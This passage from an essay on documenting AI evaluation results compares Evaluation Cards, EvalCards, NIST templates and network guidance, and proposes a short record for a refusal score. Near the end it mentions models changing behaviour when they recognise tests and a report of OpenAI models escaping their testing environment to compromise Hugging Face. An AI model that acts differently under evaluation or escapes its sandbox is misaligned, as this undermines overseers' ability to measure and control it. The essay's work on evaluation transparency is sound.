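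Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a field can be empty because nobody recorded the information. An average of 0.0% for developers seems to reflect how the data was collected more than a practice common to every company. For example, Anthropic disclosed the tools, blocked sites and total token budget behind Claude Mythos Preview's score on Humanity's Last Exam.

The audit's figure for benchmark documentation has a similar weakness. The team scored each benchmark by the share of 28 fields filled in, and the median was 10.7%, or three fields. But many of those fields come from cards that software writes from a benchmark's paper and dataset page, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a card. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% for documentation and the rest scored 11%. The median therefore reflects how many cards exist more than how well researchers document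 their benchmarks.

A reader looking at one score on a leaderboard can't tell what token limit was used, whether the company never published the limit or put it on a methodology page. In the first case the company has to publish it, and in the second someone has to attach it to the score.

### When two organisations test the same model

Readers can seldom check one organisation's score against another's. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. Where several organisations scored the same model on the same metric, their scores differed by more than five points in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%).

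Reuel and colleagues also report that scores diverged in 7.2% of the pairs with results from more than one party, and call the two figures equivalent, but the figures have different denominators. The 7.2% is a share of roughly 900 pairs, most of which probably had no metric scored by two organisations. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the paper's text lists six models with scores that diverged between organisations, while a screenshot of the benchmark's page shows 82 out of 172.

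Reported scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ widely. Different sources give GPT-5 scores from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500. With 500 problems, the standard error at those scores is at most about 1.6 points, so chance can't explain the difference. Three sources give QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, MMLU-Pro scores of 12.0%, 70.4% and 76.4%. A short token limit or a parser that missed the model's answers could produce the lowest score, but the scores alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

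The paper also cites two scores for Llama 3.2, 20.9% from one organisation and 61.8% from another. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the paper doesn't say which one either organisation tested, so the scores could be for two different models.

The five-point threshold is also the same for every benchmark, regardless of sampling error. Two extra wrong answers on a 30-problem maths contest are enough to exceed it, while a 2.5-point gap on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, would fall below it despite being well beyond chance.

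### Three conditions with no proper place

None of the missing settings behind the 96.5% concerns modality, search or citations. The database records a data type, such as text or audio, but this describes the benchmark, not the run. If someone read MMLU-Pro aloud to a voice assistant, the data type would still be text. The published list has no named field for web search or citation rules, although evaluators could record either in a free-form "additional details" field. Evaluators could therefore pass the reproducibility check by reporting the temperature and token limit, without disclosing whether the model could look up the answers.

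Reuel and colleagues say that the system covers only language models and doesn't yet support other modalities. They say the most important addition to make soon is contamination controls, including how an evaluator detects exposure to the answers. Reporting these controls would give readers part of what they need to know about web search.

A separate project with a similar name does cover modality. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on the shortcomings of evaluation reports and designed a short summary card for each model. The card lists the input and output modalities tested, so readers can tell whether a model that accepts images was tested with any. It also lists the languages tested, which may be far fewer than the model supports.

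In the sample cards, however, the modalities appear once at the top, not beside each score. That works for a model tested only on text. If a developer ran one benchmark as text and another as speech, the card would list both modalities but not show which one applied to each score.

Even so, a fixed template makes gaps easy to see, whereas readers might not notice if a developer's blog post left out the same information. On the sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, six of the 11 capability scores have no metric and the whole safety section is blank. The card for OLMo 2, another small open model, gives a safety score of 80.6 but no metric.

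NIST has drafted a broader template in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). It has eight main fields for describing a model. Only the field identifying the model is required, so evaluation is optional. NIST published the draft in July 2026, took comments until 16 September and plans to submit the finished text to the international standards process. The resulting standard would be voluntary.

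The table compares these documents with the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

| Document | Input form | Web search | Request for citations | Refusal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCards | Stated once per model | No field in sample cards | No field in sample cards | Section for safety results |
| Network guidance | No specific rule | Internet off unless the test needs it | No specific rule | Out of scope |
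| NIST's main model template | Can go in an optional field | Can go in an optional field | Can go in an optional field | Can go in an optional field, but filters are out of scope |
| Evaluation Cards database | Benchmark's data type only | No named field | No named field | Includes safety benchmarks |

The network presents internet access mainly as a way for models to cheat by finding a benchmark's answers online. Turning off access suits a test of a model's knowledge, but not a test of a product sold for its search. The guidance is less helpful for tests with search on, because it lists the model's provider, version and settings as details to report but has no separate entry for the search engine, the date or the blocked sites.

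NIST's guidance on benchmark tests, AI 800-2, also treats internet access as a particularly consequential choice because of the risk of contamination, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST released a first draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The network still cited the draft in July, and NIST appears not to have issued a final version since.

Citation rules get the least coverage, though readers may be able to recover them. An evaluator who follows the network's advice will save the prompts, which would show any request for references, and the scoring instructions, which would show any rule that unsupported claims score zero. But a reader would have to open both files to find rules that the report could state in one sentence.

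### Why refusal rates get the least guidance

Refusal rates depend heavily on test conditions, but two of these documents exclude much of what determines them. The network leaves out refusal testing, which it classes as safeguard testing. It also leaves out tests of agents and refers readers to other documents on them, including the NIST draft. Both topics may get separate guidance later.

Some of its advice still applies. It recommends that evaluators state whether safeguards were on, describe any attempts to get past them, report uncertainty and compare the judge model's verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample. Its suggestion to scan transcripts for refusal phrases needs more care, because in tests by Feng and colleagues, counting such phrases exaggerated the effect of speech on some models.

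In NIST's documentation templates, Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters, so the templates do not cover whole systems or the filters that screen a model's answers. They explain that documentation of systems is less mature and that they found no principled way to include some components and exclude others. The templates therefore do not cover the UN computing centre's World Bank system, whose refusals depend on its filters and documents as well as on Apertus.

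The draft lets anyone work around this by writing a "profile", which can add fields to the template for a particular use and make optional fields compulsory. A health regulator, for instance, could publish a profile that requires evaluation results and adds fields for input format, search and citations, though filters would still need separate treatment.

The European Union's AI Act requires model evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, as Dhar and colleagues point out. According to the network, an appendix to the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models adds that evaluations must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

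The three goals of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility all depend on test conditions. If an agent copies leaked answers, its score no longer measures research ability, so the test lacks internal validity. Results from typed requests alone are weak evidence about a voice product, which is a problem of external validity. To reproduce a search result, others need to know which search engine the evaluator used and when. A regulator could use these goals to ask for the missing details, but a developer still has to work out which details to record.

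The STREAM standard covers only how companies report tests of chemical and biological risk. Reuel and colleagues classify it as covering part of what an evaluation report should say and none of the data from the evaluation runs. A company reporting how often its model refuses voice requests about fraud would need a more general standard.

New guidance keeps appearing for other kinds of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November, with comments due by 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI, and uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task. The network had left out both uplift studies and refusals, and only uplift is starting to be covered.

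### A record for one refusal score

A usable disclosure record can be short. The invented example below continues the one from the first section, in which a model refused 150 of 200 harmful requests with search on.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model | Model M, version of 2 November 2026, through the developer's API with an ordinary account |
| Safeguards | Developer's defaults, with no attempt to get past them |
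| Input form | Typed English, one message per request, no attachments |
| Search tool | On, developer's own engine, read-only, up to 10 searches per request; the model searched on 126 of 200 |
| Search date and place | 9 November 2026, from servers in London |
| Blocked sites | Two sites hosting copies of the benchmark |
| Citation instruction | None; the judge ignored any links |
| Scaffold and settings | No scaffold beyond the search tool; default temperature; answers up to 4,000 tokens |
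| Judge | Judge model J with three labels; two people regraded 50 answers together and agreed with it on 46 |
| Items | 200 harmful requests, one answer each |
| Refused | 150 (75%, 95% interval 69–81%), including 9 that cited only a lack of sources |
| Harmful help given | 32 (16%, 95% interval 11–21%) |
| Same requests, search off | 180 refused (90%), harmful help on 14 (7%) |
| Not tested | Speech, images, other languages, requests for references, harmless requests, repeated answers |

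According to the record, the 75% refusal rate includes nine responses in which the model said only that it had found no suitable source, and it might have helped if it had found one. If those nine are not counted as refusals, the rate is 70.5%. The model never searched on 74 of the 200 requests, so any effect of retrieved pages must come from the other 126.

The interval is too narrow because it covers only sampling error, which is about 12 answers either way. The people who checked the judge disagreed with it on 8% of the answers, which would be 16 of the 200. If most of the judge's mistakes went in the same direction, they could shift the result by more than the sampling error.

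If the company is telling the truth, outsiders can see from the last row that it never tested speech, rather than testing it and withholding a bad result. The row also shows that nobody knows how often the model refuses harmless requests, so the 75% could come from careful judgement or from frequent refusals.

The "read-only" entry matters especially for agents, because a model with open internet access can do more than look things up. PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face. A reader needs to know whether a model tested "with web access" could only read pages or could also act on other people's computers.

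### What the record costs

Most of these rows require almost no extra work, because the evaluator must choose the settings anyway and standard evaluation software logs many of them. Filling in forms by hand is a bigger obstacle. Reuel and colleagues argue that it duplicates the work of writing model and system cards, and that such documentation has not been widely adopted in the past. They propose extracting the information automatically from existing material, which works only if evaluators publish that material in a form that software can read.

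The run with search off and the human check of the judge are the two rows that take the most work, but both are worth doing before enlarging the sample. Doubling the requests to 400 would narrow the interval from ±6 points to about ±4. The run with search off also takes 200 extra answers, and it shows that refusals are 15 points lower when the model can search.

A small developer might not be able to afford either. Dhar and colleagues say that reporting rules should not force developers to run tests that need excessive computing power. The record does not force them to run such tests, because "not tested" counts as a complete answer.

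Some products change every week, and Amironesei and Dunietz accept that thorough documentation is harder to keep current. But after the product changes, a dated record is still evidence about the version of 2 November, and readers can see how old the record is. If a company's website gives a score of 75% without a date, readers may assume it applies to the current product.

The date is useful even if the model's name stays the same, because the network warns that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example by compressing it to save money or changing how much text it accepts. A search engine can also change without notice. Rerunning 50 of the requests each month would be cheap, but the standard error would be about six points, so it would detect only a large change.

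### What to keep back

Publishing how a test works could help developers train for it. If a developer knows that a refusal test uses typed English with search off, it can improve refusals under those conditions and neglect speech. This is a good reason to hide the questions, as NIST does in its AITE programme, but a weak one for hiding the conditions. Buyers need to know the conditions to interpret the score, and evaluators can vary them in the next round.

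Models may also learn to recognise tests. The network notes that a model's behaviour may shift when something in the input suggests an evaluation. Detailed descriptions of a test could end up in training data and make the test easier to recognise. Exact prompts seem a greater risk than a line saying "typed English, search on", so an evaluator could publish the line immediately and withhold the prompts until the benchmark is retired.

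Whether to publish the list of blocked sites is harder to decide, because people could use it to find the answers. Publishing the list is probably right for a public benchmark, as Anthropic did for Humanity's Last Exam, because anyone with a search engine can find the copies. If questions from a private test have leaked, it would be safer to publish only the number of blocked sites and share the list privately with other evaluators.

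Safety results can also help attackers. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that documentation can help malicious users misuse a model, and that the same details may be valuable to honest readers. The record above shows that this model refuses less often when search is on, which would be useful to someone seeking harmful help. But that person could discover it by turning search on, whereas a hospital choosing a product is unlikely to run 400 harmful requests to find out.

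There is more reason to withhold the wording of a successful jailbreak or the threshold of a filter, because these take skill and time to discover and few buyers need them. In the NIST draft, public documents are expected to be less complete than those for regulators or business partners, and the same division would work here. For example, an evaluator could publish that it tried 12 methods of getting past the safeguards and how often they worked, and give the methods themselves to a regulator. If a test uncovers a serious weakness that the developer can fix quickly, a short delay before publication is also reasonable, but an indefinite one would let a company use security as an excuse for hiding a bad score.

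### The line most people will read

Few readers will study a table of 14 rows, and many people who rely on scores aren't technical. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform third-party certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to acknowledge readers without a technical background. An insurance underwriter, for example, may see only one number in a supplier's application.

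Evaluation Cards shows the same record in two ways. Researchers see the names of the missing fields, while everyone else sees plain sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Amironesei and Dunietz similarly suggest separate versions for different audiences, or documents that reveal detail in stages, though they concede that extra versions take more work to maintain.

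Interviewees liked Evaluation Cards, and one policy specialist said it saved a great deal of time. But there were only a dozen interviews, and Reuel and colleagues have not yet run systematic usability tests. A stronger test would give buyers the same scores with and without the evaluation conditions and see whether the conditions helped them choose more suitable products.

Reuel and colleagues also worry about "safetywashing", in which a company presents complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation. Every field in the record above could be accurate even if the 200 requests were so crude that any model would refuse them. For this reason, Evaluation Cards includes no grades or pass marks. But it does include a completeness score from 0 to 1, which a company could easily present as a grade in its marketing.

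People who copy a score are most likely to include the test conditions if both are in the same sentence. For the invented model, that sentence could read: "Refused 75% of 200 harmful requests (typed English, web search on, default safeguards, November 2026); speech and images not tested." This is short enough to go under a chart or into a press release, with a link to the full record.
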